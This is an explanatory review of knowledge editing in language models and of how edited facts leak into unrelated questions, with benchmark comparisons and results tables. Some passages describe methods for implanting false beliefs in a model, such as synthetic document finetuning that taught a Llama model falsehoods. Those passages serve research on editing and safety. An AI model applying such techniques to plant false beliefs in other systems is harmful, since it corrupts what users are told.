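# Overgeneralisation of edited facts in language models

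## What is a knowledge edit, and where should it apply?

A knowledge edit changes a trained language model so that it gives a new answer about one fact. The change should be narrow. A model edited to name a new prime minister should name that person whenever a question calls for it, but should answer questions about chemistry or earlier prime ministers as it did before. Edited models often give the new answer to questions where it is false. Using an edited fact outside the set of questions it should affect is called overgeneralisation, and a single case is called a leak.

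Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", an example from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, GPT reliably continues with "Seattle". An answer of several tokens gets the product of their probabilities, so that (taking each word as one token)

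P("Steve Jobs" | prompt) = P("Steve" | prompt) × P("Jobs" | prompt, "Steve").

The model's probabilities come from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, which hold facts only implicitly. The model has no table with a row for the Space Needle. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the model's answers also depend on how a question is phrased. Editing a fact is therefore messier than correcting an entry in a database.

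People want to edit facts in models because the world changes after training stops. For example, a model trained in 2019 might still rate Theresa May likelier than Boris Johnson as the British prime minister (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Fast Model Editing at Scale*). Retraining would fix that, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of the original LLaMA model at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than $2.4 million. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that control over a model's factual beliefs could also be a useful safety tool.

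### One fact in three parts

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The running example comes from Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. The subject is Microsoft, the relation is "founded by", the object is Bill Gates, and the edit replaces Bill Gates with Steve Jobs. Steve Jobs is then the edited answer, written o* in formulas. (Microsoft in fact had two founders, Gates and Paul Allen. The format has room for one, and most editing methods take it that a subject and relation have a single object.)

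### Ways to put the fact in

The simplest way to edit a fact is to continue training the model on the new version. Fine-tuning on "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs" changes the weights to make "Steve Jobs" more likely after "Microsoft was founded by". Unconstrained fine-tuning changes many weights and may disturb unrelated knowledge. Constrained fine-tuning limits these changes, but the model then tends to learn little beyond the exact wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Constrained fine-tuning scored 0.99 on the edited prompts but 0.28 on rewordings of them.

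MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, puts a learned editor between the gradient and the weights. Small networks take the gradient that fine-tuning would have used and turn it into a more targeted change. To train them, the researchers take many sample edits, each with a rewording x′ whose right answer is y′ and an unrelated question x_loc, and minimise

c · [−log p_edited(y′ | x′)] + KL(p_original(· | x_loc) ‖ p_edited(· | x_loc)).

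The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to give the new answer to the reworded question, and the constant c sets that term's weight. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the edit has changed the model's output on the unrelated question. That question is drawn at random (for example, "What team does Messi play for?"), so training rarely includes the most worrying cases, such as questions about other Microsoft facts.

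Direct weight edits need no trained editor. ROME, from the Space Needle paper, calculates a change to one layer in the middle of the network, where the model processes the end of the subject's name, so that "Microsoft" now retrieves "Steve Jobs". Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters) and can write thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a safeguard by first removing the parts of the change that would alter the layer's output on a sample of other facts, typically 100,000 from Wikipedia. This protects the model's other knowledge only to the extent that the sample represents it.

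External-memory methods store edits separately and leave the model's original weights unchanged. GRACE, by Hartvigsen and colleagues, stores the model's internal activation for the edited question as a key, paired with a replacement value. If a later question produces an activation within a set radius of the key, GRACE uses the stored value; otherwise the original model answers. A larger radius covers more rewordings of the edited question but also more unrelated questions. *WISE* (2024) uses an activation score to decide which questions to route to a side memory. In its tests, the score was low for almost all unrelated questions.

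The easiest way to make an edit is to put the new fact in the prompt, before the question. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called IKE, which adds worked demonstrations of how to use such a fact. The edit lasts only while the text stays in the prompt, and models do not always follow the prompt.

Document training instead imitates how a model originally learned its facts. In this method, called synthetic document finetuning, researchers generate many texts that treat a claim as true and fine-tune the model on them. For a claim about Microsoft, these might be company histories and interviews. Slocum and colleagues used it to teach a 70-billion-parameter Llama model several falsehoods, including that cakes bake at 450°F. They then asked for estimates that depended on the claim indirectly, such as a bakery's budget for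 maintaining its equipment. Models that had learned the claim from documents or from the prompt used it in their estimates, while models with direct weight edits largely failed to. When challenged, the prompted models tended to abandon the claim, but the document-trained models mostly kept it.

### Scope

*ALOE* (2026) splits editing into two problems, deciding what to write and deciding which internal states should receive the new information (the "address"). For example, an edit to a person's birthplace should apply to every rewording of the birthplace question without changing the model's answers about the person's employer.

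An edit's scope is the set of questions whose answers it should change. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) made this notion explicit in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. For the Microsoft edit, we can sort questions by hand into those in scope and those outside it. Six of the eight questions below come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Question | Right answer before | Right answer after | In scope? |
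|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the founder of Microsoft? | Bill Gates | Steve Jobs | Yes, the edited question |
| Who established Microsoft? | Bill Gates | Steve Jobs | Yes, a rewording |
| True or false: Bill Gates founded Microsoft. | True | False | Yes, a consequence |
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Harvard | Reed College | Yes, a consequence |
| Which university did Bill Gates attend? | Harvard | Harvard | No |
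| When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 | 1975 | No, same subject but another relation |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | Jeff Bezos | No, same relation but another subject |
| Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | Jeff Bezos | No, despite the opening sentence |

A rewording like the one in the second row is a paraphrase question, and the edited answer is correct for it. In a constrained question, the subject, the relation or the type of answer rules out the edited answer, as when the question asks for a year. The university question in the fourth row is both in scope and constrained. Its answer should change, but Steve Jobs is not a university, so a model that replies "Steve Jobs" has still leaked the edited answer.

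Some formal definitions conflict with this. The survey by Wang and colleagues defines in-scope inputs as the ways of asking about the edited subject and relation. For every other input x, the edited model f* must satisfy f*(x) = f(x), where f is the original model. Read literally, this means the university answer must not change. Yet the survey also introduces a measure called portability, on which a model scores higher for making such changes. The definition by Mitchell and colleagues avoids this conflict because it includes whatever the new fact entails in the scope.

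They also concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", and such cases are easy to find. For example, an edit that makes Jobs the founder of Microsoft does not settle who ran the company in the 1990s. In reality Gates did, but if Jobs had founded it, he might have run it himself or hired Gates. A fair test has to leave such questions out.

Among questions that clearly fall inside or outside an edit's scope, the hard ones are those close to the boundary. The editor SERAC stores edits in an external memory and uses a trained classifier to predict whether a new question falls within the scope of one of them. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) found that SERAC preserved the model's behaviour on 89.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects, but on only 33.1% of unrelated questions about the edited subject itself, probably because the classifier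 relied on the subject's name.

### When the old answer stays right

The Microsoft edit changes a fact about the past, so that Gates never founded the company. Most real updates instead record a change in the world. For example, Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president of the United States on 20 January 2025. A model whose training data ends in 2024 needs an edit with the United States as subject, "president" as relation, and Trump in place of Biden as object. After the edit, the model should answer "Donald Trump" when asked "Who is the president?", and its answer about the president's party should change too. It should still answer "Joe Biden" when asked "Who was president in 2023?"

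An edit specifies a subject, a relation and an object but no date, so it doesn't indicate where the old answer still holds. Conditional questions set a date, a premise or a story in which the edited fact may not hold. They take some care to write. If an edit makes Trump the current president, for example, "Who was president in 2018?" cannot catch a leak, because he was president then too. A small difference in dates can also put a claim outside an edit's scope. In the fact-checking data of Mitchell and colleagues, one edit concerns which American football teams reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, and the same claim about 1995 to 2017 is out of scope.

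### Four kinds of failure

Suppose someone asks the university question of a model with the Microsoft edit. The reply "Steve Jobs" is a leak. The reply "Harvard" is a reversion, in which the model gives the old answer where the new one is right, as though Gates were still the founder. Answering "Bill Gates" to "Who established Microsoft?" is a plainer example of reversion. Both wrong answers to the university question also show a failure to carry the edited fact to its consequences, which would have led to "Stanford". The categories overlap because this third label describes which question the model got wrong, whereas leak and reversion describe which wrong answer it gave. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them by recording separate probabilities for the correct, original and edited answers.

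Whether an edited model applies the consequences of a new fact depends partly on how one asks. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited four models of up to 9 billion parameters and asked them questions like the university one as ordinary chat messages instead of sentences to complete. Qwen3.5-9B, edited with ROME, scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, against 6.4 without the edit. In most of the answers judged correct, it reasoned step by step, first naming the new founder and then recalling the rest. Most answers got either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%). When the researchers used sentence completion, the same edit still leaked on many other questions about the subject, so success with consequences is not evidence that an edit doesn't leak.

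Model damage is a general loss of ability after editing. A damaged model can make errors on many subjects, including ones unrelated to Steve Jobs. The damage is most visible after many edits in a row. Fang and colleagues describe how small distortions accumulate until the model forgets what it knew and can no longer write coherent sentences. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang et al., 2024) also treats damage separately from unintended changes to particular facts.

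Single outputs can be hard to classify. In an example from Hsueh and colleagues, an edit moves the Louvre to London. The model may then name London in an unrelated context, which is a leak. It may also become more likely to mention Big Ben when the Louvre comes up, which a test that checks only for the word "London" would miss. When Meng and colleagues used an older learned editor to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL produced a passage ending in "medicine medicine medicine", which looks like both a leak and damage.

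### Why the test facts are false

Researchers test edits with false statements, such as "Steve Jobs founded Microsoft", because a model that gives the new answer after a true edit may have known it all along. GPT-J, for example, scored 26% before any edit on zsRE, a question set that Meng and colleagues used for true facts. CounterFact, the collection of 21,919 false statements introduced with ROME, avoids most of this problem by using objects that initially score low compared with the true ones. If an edited model names Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, that answer almost certainly came from the edit. The same is true when the new answer leaks into prompts where the edit shouldn't apply.

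Counterfactual edits are somewhat unlike the edits made in ordinary use. Hartvigsen and colleagues objected to synthetic edits as an unrealistic test and instead corrected mistakes that models had actually made, such as false sentences in generated biographies. A false edit about Gates and Microsoft conflicts with the rest of what the model learned about them, while the 2025 change of president contradicts much less. This difference probably matters, since Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world were more brittle than plausible ones, even with document training. A leak rate measured on counterfactual edits is therefore good evidence of how an editing method behaves under those conditions, but weaker evidence of how often a true update would leak.

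## How do tests detect a leaked fact?

A researcher tests for a leak by asking an edited model a question whose right answer is not the edited answer, then checking whether the model favours the edited answer. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, differ in how closely their questions relate to the edited fact and in how they score answers. Some scores don't separate leaks from other mistakes.

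### Neighbouring subjects

CounterFact (2022), the collection of false statements released with ROME, has three main kinds of question for each edit. The first is the edited statement with its object missing. The second is a paraphrase, sometimes with an irrelevant sentence in front. The third is about a neighbouring subject, one that had the same answer before the edit. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) gives an example in which the edit moves Leonardo Balada's job from Pittsburgh to Paris. The physicist Carlo Rovelli also worked in Pittsburgh, so the edited model should still complete "Carlo Rovelli was employed in" with "Pittsburgh".

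CounterFact's neighbourhood score is the share of neighbour questions on which the edited model gives the true object a higher probability than the edited one. The neighbourhood magnitude is the average gap between those two probabilities. Neighbour questions can detect that a model has tied the new answer to the relation, for example if it now gives Paris as everyone's place of work, but not that it has tied the answer to the subject, because the subject never appears in them.

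Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found leaks that this test misses. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Their benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore puts the edited statement before every neighbour question. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The test prompt is that false statement followed by "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French.

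The extra sentence lowered the neighbourhood score for every model and method:

| Model | Editing method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
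| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |

Unedited models lose points too, possibly because language models tend to repeat text from earlier in the prompt. Adding the sentence lowered the unedited GPT-J's score by 20 points. The ROME-edited model lost 46 points and the MEMIT-edited model lost 42, so the unedited model's drop was a little under half of each. On GPT-2 XL, the ROME-edited model favoured the edited answer on about 86% of the neighbour questions, against 48% for the unedited model.

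Constrained fine-tuning ranks first among the editing methods on CounterFact+, but last or joint last on CounterFact. Its lead on CounterFact+ may reflect weak learning, because the method also does worse on paraphrase questions, and a fact that a model has barely learned is unlikely to leak.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a score that looks beyond the two named answers. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unedited model's probabilities P and the edited model's probabilities P* for the next token w:

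Σ P(w) · log[P(w) / P*(w)], summed over the whole vocabulary.

After the Louvre edit, for instance, mentioning the museum also made "Vatican" more likely, which comparing only "Paris" with "Rome" would not detect. On GPT-J, putting the edited statement before the prompt raised the divergence about elevenfold for MEMIT and fivefold for ROME, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. However, the measure responds to any change, including changes unrelated to the edited answer.

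### Other facts about the same subject

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents RippleEdits, a benchmark with questions that name the edited subject. It covers 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. Two of its six criteria concern answers that the edit should not change.

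The first of these is relation specificity, which covers other facts about the edited subject. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should still name the same mother. To choose such questions, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand which relations depend on which others. (Sorting them is hard. The paper also contains a rule that derives a person's mother from their siblings, so even the Prince example is debatable.)

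The second is preservation, which applies when a relation can have several valid objects. For example, Prince's sister Tyka Nelson is still his sister after the edit. The questions explicitly exclude the edited answer, Y, with wording such as "The award received by X which is not Y is", so a model that replies "Y" has clearly leaked the edited fact.

The other four criteria cover logical consequences, combinations of facts and alternative names. Some of their questions can't expose a leak because the edited answer is correct for them. For example, Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so after the Prince edit, "Nicholas Carminowe" is a right answer to a question about the siblings of the label's founder. Like paraphrase questions, these questions test whether the model has learned the new fact.

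Cohen and colleagues tested only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so relation specificity starts at 100%. After editing, GPT-2 XL scored 37.6% with ROME, 39.1% with MEMIT and 34.4% with MEND, which means it lost most of its correct answers about the edited subjects. Filtering the questions this way kept only about a third of those on recent and random facts for GPT-J, compared with 76% for popular subjects, so the results describe facts that the model already knew well.

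It is unclear how many of the lost answers were leaks. The researchers sorted 200 failures for each of several models into old answers, refusals (such as "unknown") and everything else. With ROME on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, 24% of the failures were old answers, 40% were refusals and 36% were everything else. Leaks would fall in the last group, along with other wrong names and unrelated text.

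### Four tasks that provoke leaks

Zhang and colleagues designed the benchmark EVOKE to measure the edited answer directly. It has 1,489 edits and four "overfit tasks", in which the correct answer is never the edited one. In one edit, the musician Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia instead of London.

- Relation specificity keeps the relation and changes the subject, as in "Max Mosley originates from" (London).
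- Prefix distraction puts the edited statement in front of the same question, as in CounterFact+.
- Subject specificity keeps the subject and changes the relation, as in "The profession of Spike Hughes is" (musician).
- Multi-hop reasoning needs the new fact as a step towards another answer, as in a question about the famous food of the city he comes from (cheesesteaks).

"Relation specificity" means different things in different benchmarks. RippleEdits uses the name for the test that EVOKE calls subject specificity, while EVOKE uses it for CounterFact's test of neighbouring subjects.

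Comparing results across tasks helps to locate the faulty association. If leaks appear when the question keeps the subject but not when it keeps the relation, the edit has probably tied the new answer to the subject alone. Relation specificity and prefix distraction have 10,310 questions each, but multi-hop reasoning has only 822 and subject specificity 458. A pooled average would mostly reflect the two larger tasks, so Zhang and colleagues report each task separately.

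The wording of some multi-hop questions hinted at the type of answer, so an unedited model could sometimes guess an answer that should have required the edit. Before using these questions, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase them to remove the hints.

EVOKE records three probabilities for each question:

- correct answer probability = P(correct answer | question)
- original answer probability = P(answer before the edit | question)
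- direct probability = P(edited answer | question).

Two further scores compare them across a set of questions:

- Editing Overfit Score = share of questions with P(correct) > P(edited)
- Answer Modify Score = share of questions with P(correct) > P(original).

The name of the first score, the Editing Overfit Score, is misleading because a high score is good. This follows from the formula, and the paper's tables also mark higher values as better. However, the paper's text describes the score as the proportion of cases "where the model overfits by favoring the edit target", which would make a high score bad. The overfit rate, the share of questions on which the edited answer beats the correct one, is 100% minus this score (ignoring ties). An Editing Overfit Score of 30% therefore means that the edited answer beat the correct one on 70% of the questions.

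### A worked example

Suppose an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns give the pre-edit values for questions whose correct answer differs from the edited one.

| Question | P(correct) | P(original) | P(edited) | P(correct) before | P(edited) before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who established Microsoft? | Steve Jobs, 0.60 | Bill Gates, 0.10 | 0.60 | – | – |
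| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Reed College, 0.15 | Harvard, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 1975, 0.10 | 1975, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos, 0.50 | Jeff Bezos, 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos, 0.15 | Jeff Bezos, 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

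The correct answer to the paraphrase question is the edited one, so only the Answer Modify Score applies. This is a success because 0.60 is more than 0.10, so the edit worked, at least for this wording.

The university question fails both comparisons. The model gives the correct answer, "Reed College", a probability of 0.15, which is lower than the 0.40 for "Steve Jobs" (a leak) and the 0.20 for "Harvard" (a reversion). The question about the founding year also fails the Editing Overfit Score. The Answer Modify Score doesn't apply to that question because its correct and original answers are the same.

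CounterFact wouldn't test this edit with Amazon, because the neighbouring subjects it uses share the old answer, and Bill Gates didn't found Amazon. The neighbourhood magnitude can still be calculated the same way. The model passes on the plain Amazon question, with a magnitude of 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. When the edited statement is placed before the question, as in CounterFact+, the model fails, with a magnitude of 0.15 − 0.70 = −0.55.

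After the edit, the model passes one of the four constrained questions, so its Editing Overfit Score is 25% and its overfit rate is 75%. Before the edit, its score was 75% because it failed only the question with the prefix. The edit therefore accounts for two of the three failures.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, treat each name as one token and lump all other tokens together. The plain Amazon question gives

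0.60 · ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.05) + 0.38 · ln(0.38/0.45) ≈ 0.03.

The same sum for the question with the prefix is about 0.20. The edit changes the model's output much more when the prompt mentions Microsoft, even though both questions are about Amazon.

### Combined criteria and mined rules

*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these criteria in one benchmark of 311,000 entries from 25 fields of knowledge. A program collects chains of linked facts from Wikidata, an open database, and a language model turns each chain into a question. The answer should reflect the edit if the chain contains the whole edited fact, and stay the same if it contains only part of the fact or none of it.

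This method produces questions that overlap with an edit in several ways at once. Edited models found questions harder when they shared both the relation and the object with the edit than when they shared only the object. Adding reasoning steps to out-of-scope questions didn't lower the scores and sometimes raised them. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer, more complex sentences look less like the edited one, so there is less interference.

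The standard benchmarks mostly lack conditional questions. Chen and colleagues compare eleven benchmarks, including their own, on features such as rewording, reasoning over several facts and shared subjects. None of these features is a date, premise or story that limits where the new fact holds, though a few separate tests do set dates. Prefix distraction adds text before the question, but that text repeats the edit rather than restricting it. A model could do well on all four EVOKE tasks and still name Trump as the president in 2023.

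The most recent test is *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, June 2026), which automates questions about consequences. A program finds regularities in a graph of facts, and a language model writes questions from them. The score for each answer depends on how many words it shares with the expected answer. GPT-2 large with constrained fine-tuning scored 24.58 out of 100 on edited facts but only 0.45 on their supposed consequences.

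This benchmark adds little for detecting leaks. It doesn't count how often a model gives the edited answer, and a model could pass its main example by leaking the edit. The example changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from the United Kingdom to Australia, then expects the same answer for her husband under a rule that spouses share a citizenship. But marriage doesn't entail shared citizenship, and a model that answers "Australia" whenever Hobson is mentioned would pass.

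There is also reason to doubt that the questions depend on the edits. One editing method, Knowledge Neurons, scored 1.34 on edited facts and 14.26 on their supposed consequences. A model that has hardly learned a fact can't do much with it, so many of these questions probably have answers that the model knew anyway. (One sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation.)

### Is it a leak or damage?

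A wrong answer to "When was Microsoft founded?" is a leak only if the answer is "Steve Jobs". RippleEdits and the logical-rules benchmark compare answers with the expected one, and UniEdit compares them with the unedited model's, so "1982" and "Steve Jobs" score equally badly on all three. A drop in locality on these benchmarks may therefore indicate damage to the model rather than a leak.

The Editing Overfit Score compares the probabilities of the correct answer and the edited answer, so it can still mislead. Suppose an edit damages the model so that the probability of "1975" falls from 0.20 to 0.001, while "Steve Jobs" stays at 0.01. The question now counts as a failure, although the edited answer is no more likely than before. In another model, "1975" might stay at 0.20 while "Steve Jobs" rises from 0.01 to 0.19. That question still counts as a pass, although the edited answer is now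 19 times as likely. Measuring the direct probability of the edited answer before and after the edit distinguishes the two cases.

The overfit rate includes errors the model already made before the edit, so it should be compared with the unedited model's rate. Unedited GPT-J favoured the edited answer on 35% of EVOKE's prefix-distraction questions, 20% of those on subject specificity, 16% of those on relation specificity and 6% of the multi-hop ones. Prefix distraction and relation specificity use the same underlying questions, so a false sentence in the prompt was enough to raise the unedited model's rate from 16% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates after most successful edits.

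The 20% for subject specificity may come partly from questions that unedited GPT-J couldn't answer. On the subject specificity questions, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 7% and the edited answer 0.6%. When a model doesn't know the answer, both probabilities may be tiny, and which one is larger means little. RippleEdits avoids this problem by dropping questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit. EVOKE and CounterFact+ keep them and report the unedited model's score.

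### Probabilities and written answers

Comparing two probabilities ignores every other possible answer. In the worked example, "Steve Jobs" has a probability of 0.30 and "1975" has 0.10, but the remaining 0.60 might include 0.35 for "1976". A program that picks the most likely answer would then write "1976", which is wrong but not a leak. The overfit rate measures how often the edited answer is more probable than the correct one, which can differ from how often a user would see the edited answer.

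The choice of scoring can change which editing method looks best. Pohl and colleagues tested GPT-J on 2,048 CounterFact entries, making 16 edits at a time. When they compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, MEMIT scored 0.866 and putting the new facts in the prompt scored 0.794. When they let the model write 20 tokens and searched the text for the expected answer, MEMIT scored 0.462 and the prompt method 0.511. These scores combine questions inside and outside the edits' scope, so they aren't leak rates, but the same choice of scoring arises when measuring leaks.

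Searching text for a name can produce false matches. One edit made Rome the place where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. The edited model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and, several sentences later, that he was born in Rome. The search counted this as a success because "Rome" appeared in the text. A leak test could go wrong in the same way. "The founder, Steve Jobs, attended Reed College" is a correct answer under the Microsoft edit, but a search for "Steve Jobs" would flag it as a leak. Pohl and colleagues found that false matches were more common in texts longer than about 30 tokens. They suggest having another language model judge the answers. In a small trial on 200 hand-checked examples, a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with people slightly more often than the search did.

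Another shortcut, teacher forcing, gives the model part of the right answer and tests the rest. To check for "Steve Jobs", the tester gives the model "Steve" and checks whether it predicts "Jobs", even if it would never have started with "Steve". Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates scores on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. With teacher forcing, AlphaEdit scored 96% on the edited questions and a newer method, UltraEdit, scored 90%. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, the scores fell to 78% and 59%.

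### When the edited answer doesn't appear

If a model never gives the edited answer to the wrong question, the edit may be well contained, or the model may hardly have learned the fact. The UniEdit results for GRACE, which stores edits in an external memory, illustrate this. On GPT-2 XL, GRACE scored 99.99 out of 100 for leaving unrelated answers alone, but 28.00 on questions whose answers should have reflected the edit. The unedited model scored 28.04 on the same questions. GRACE had almost no effect beyond the edited question itself, so little could leak.

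Paraphrase questions guard against this mistake, because if a model fails them, its results aren't useful evidence about leaks. But passing a paraphrase question shows only that the fact is available through that form of question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, using invented countries and capitals. They first trained one copy of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on facts written only as statements, and a second copy on the same facts in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on new facts, all written as statements like "The capital of X is Y".

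Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. With the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy got 0% and the second 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts didn't help. But it did have the facts, since its accuracy on the second prompt rose from 0% to 96.3% when the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the first prompt produced.

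A leak test could miss a leaked fact if every question is written as a list entry. The edited model might never give a newly learned answer in that form, but still give it when the same questions are written as sentences. To check for this, researchers can ask for the edited fact in the same form as the leak question. For example, before treating a correct reply to "- Founding year of Microsoft:" as evidence that the edit hasn't leaked, a researcher should check that the model completes "- Founder of Microsoft:" with the edited answer, "Steve Jobs". The last few words of the prompt matter most. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, changing the end of a list prompt from a colon to "is" restored most of the missing answers, while adding an unrelated passage at the start did not change which forms worked.

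Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and didn't test direct weight edits such as ROME. The gap also varied between models, and Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60% on the list form without any help. Larger models with more varied training may depend less on the form of a question, but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that even frontier models often fail to recall facts they hold. In its tests, they held nearly all the facts, and reasoning before answering helped them recall some they had otherwise missed.

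Edited models show a similar gap between question formats. Gu and colleagues found that a model edited with a method called RLEdit wrote the new answer 73% of the time when asked directly, but chose it only 42% of the time from a list that included both the old and new answers. The unedited model chose it from the list 34% of the time. Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits produce "surface compliance" without replacing what the model had stored. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that the model may instead have stored the new fact but fail to use it in multiple-choice questions. Either way, a multiple-choice test of that model would probably find fewer leaks than a test that lets it write freely.

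## How often do edited models give the edited answer to the wrong question?

After a single edit with MEMIT, Llama-3.1-8B ranks the edited answer above the correct one on 72.9% of questions about another attribute of the same subject, compared with 2.2% before the edit. On questions about the same relation but a different subject, the rates are 18.3% after the edit and 10.4% before it.

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues ran the EVOKE benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and the much smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B. They tested each model after one edit at a time, so damage that builds up over many edits can't explain the results. The table gives their overfit rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. The last column shows how often the new answer beat the old one on paraphrase questions, as a check on whether the edit worked.

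| Editing method | Same subject, other attribute | Other subject, same relation | Edited statement in front | Multi-hop question | Paraphrases (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 10.4 | 30.9 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.2 | 92.2 | 96.0 | 71.3 | 98.7 |
| MEND | 26.0 | 60.1 | 80.9 | 45.3 | 77.6 |
| ROME | 57.4 | 15.5 | 45.2 | 32.6 | 99.2 |
| MEMIT | 72.9 | 18.3 | 72.3 | 43.4 | 99.4 |

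The first column is based on only 458 questions, so MEMIT's figure has a margin of error of about four points either way, which is small compared with a rise of 71 points.

### Leaks by subject and leaks by relation

After ROME and MEMIT edits, the model gives the edited answer mostly to other questions about the same subject. On the three larger models, MEMIT raised the overfit rate by 68 to 71 points for other attributes of the edited subject, but by only 5 to 8 points for other subjects. This is consistent with how both methods change what the model retrieves when it reads the subject's name. Someone who checked a ROME edit of Microsoft by asking about Amazon and Apple would see little wrong, and could easily miss that the model now favours "Steve Jobs" as the answer to "When was Microsoft founded?"

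Fine-tuning and MEND also spread the edited answer to questions about the same relation for other subjects. Fine-tuned Llama favoured the edited answer on 92% of these questions, so after the Microsoft edit it would probably name Jobs as the founder of Amazon too. Some of this is due to damage to the model. On Mistral-7B, fine-tuning raised the overfit rate above 94% on all four tasks, and the model's chat replies scored 21.4 out of 100 for fluency, down from 98.6 before the edit.

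Putting the edited statement in front of the question has a less consistent effect. MEMIT added 41 points to the overfit rate on Llama, 23 on Mistral and 10 on Qwen3.5-9B. The unedited models already fail about a third of these questions.

### Earlier results

The subject pattern was already clear in 2024, when Zhang and colleagues introduced EVOKE and ran it on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. The next table lists their overfit rates beside the newer ones.

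| Model | Same subject: unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Other subject: unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2024) | 14.4 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 20.4 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-J (2024) | 19.7 | 93.2 | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 17.9 |
| Llama-2-7B (2024) | 2.6 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 17.1 | 18.9 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2026) | 2.2 | 57.4 | 72.9 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B (2026) | 2.4 | 50.9 | 70.3 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
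| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 6.3 | 67.3 | 75.3 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 18.6 |

The error is hardly less common in newer models. After a MEMIT edit, every model gives the edited answer to between 70% and 82% of other questions about the same subject. ROME's rate is lower on the newer models than the 93% on GPT-J, but GPT-J already gave some of those answers before the edit.

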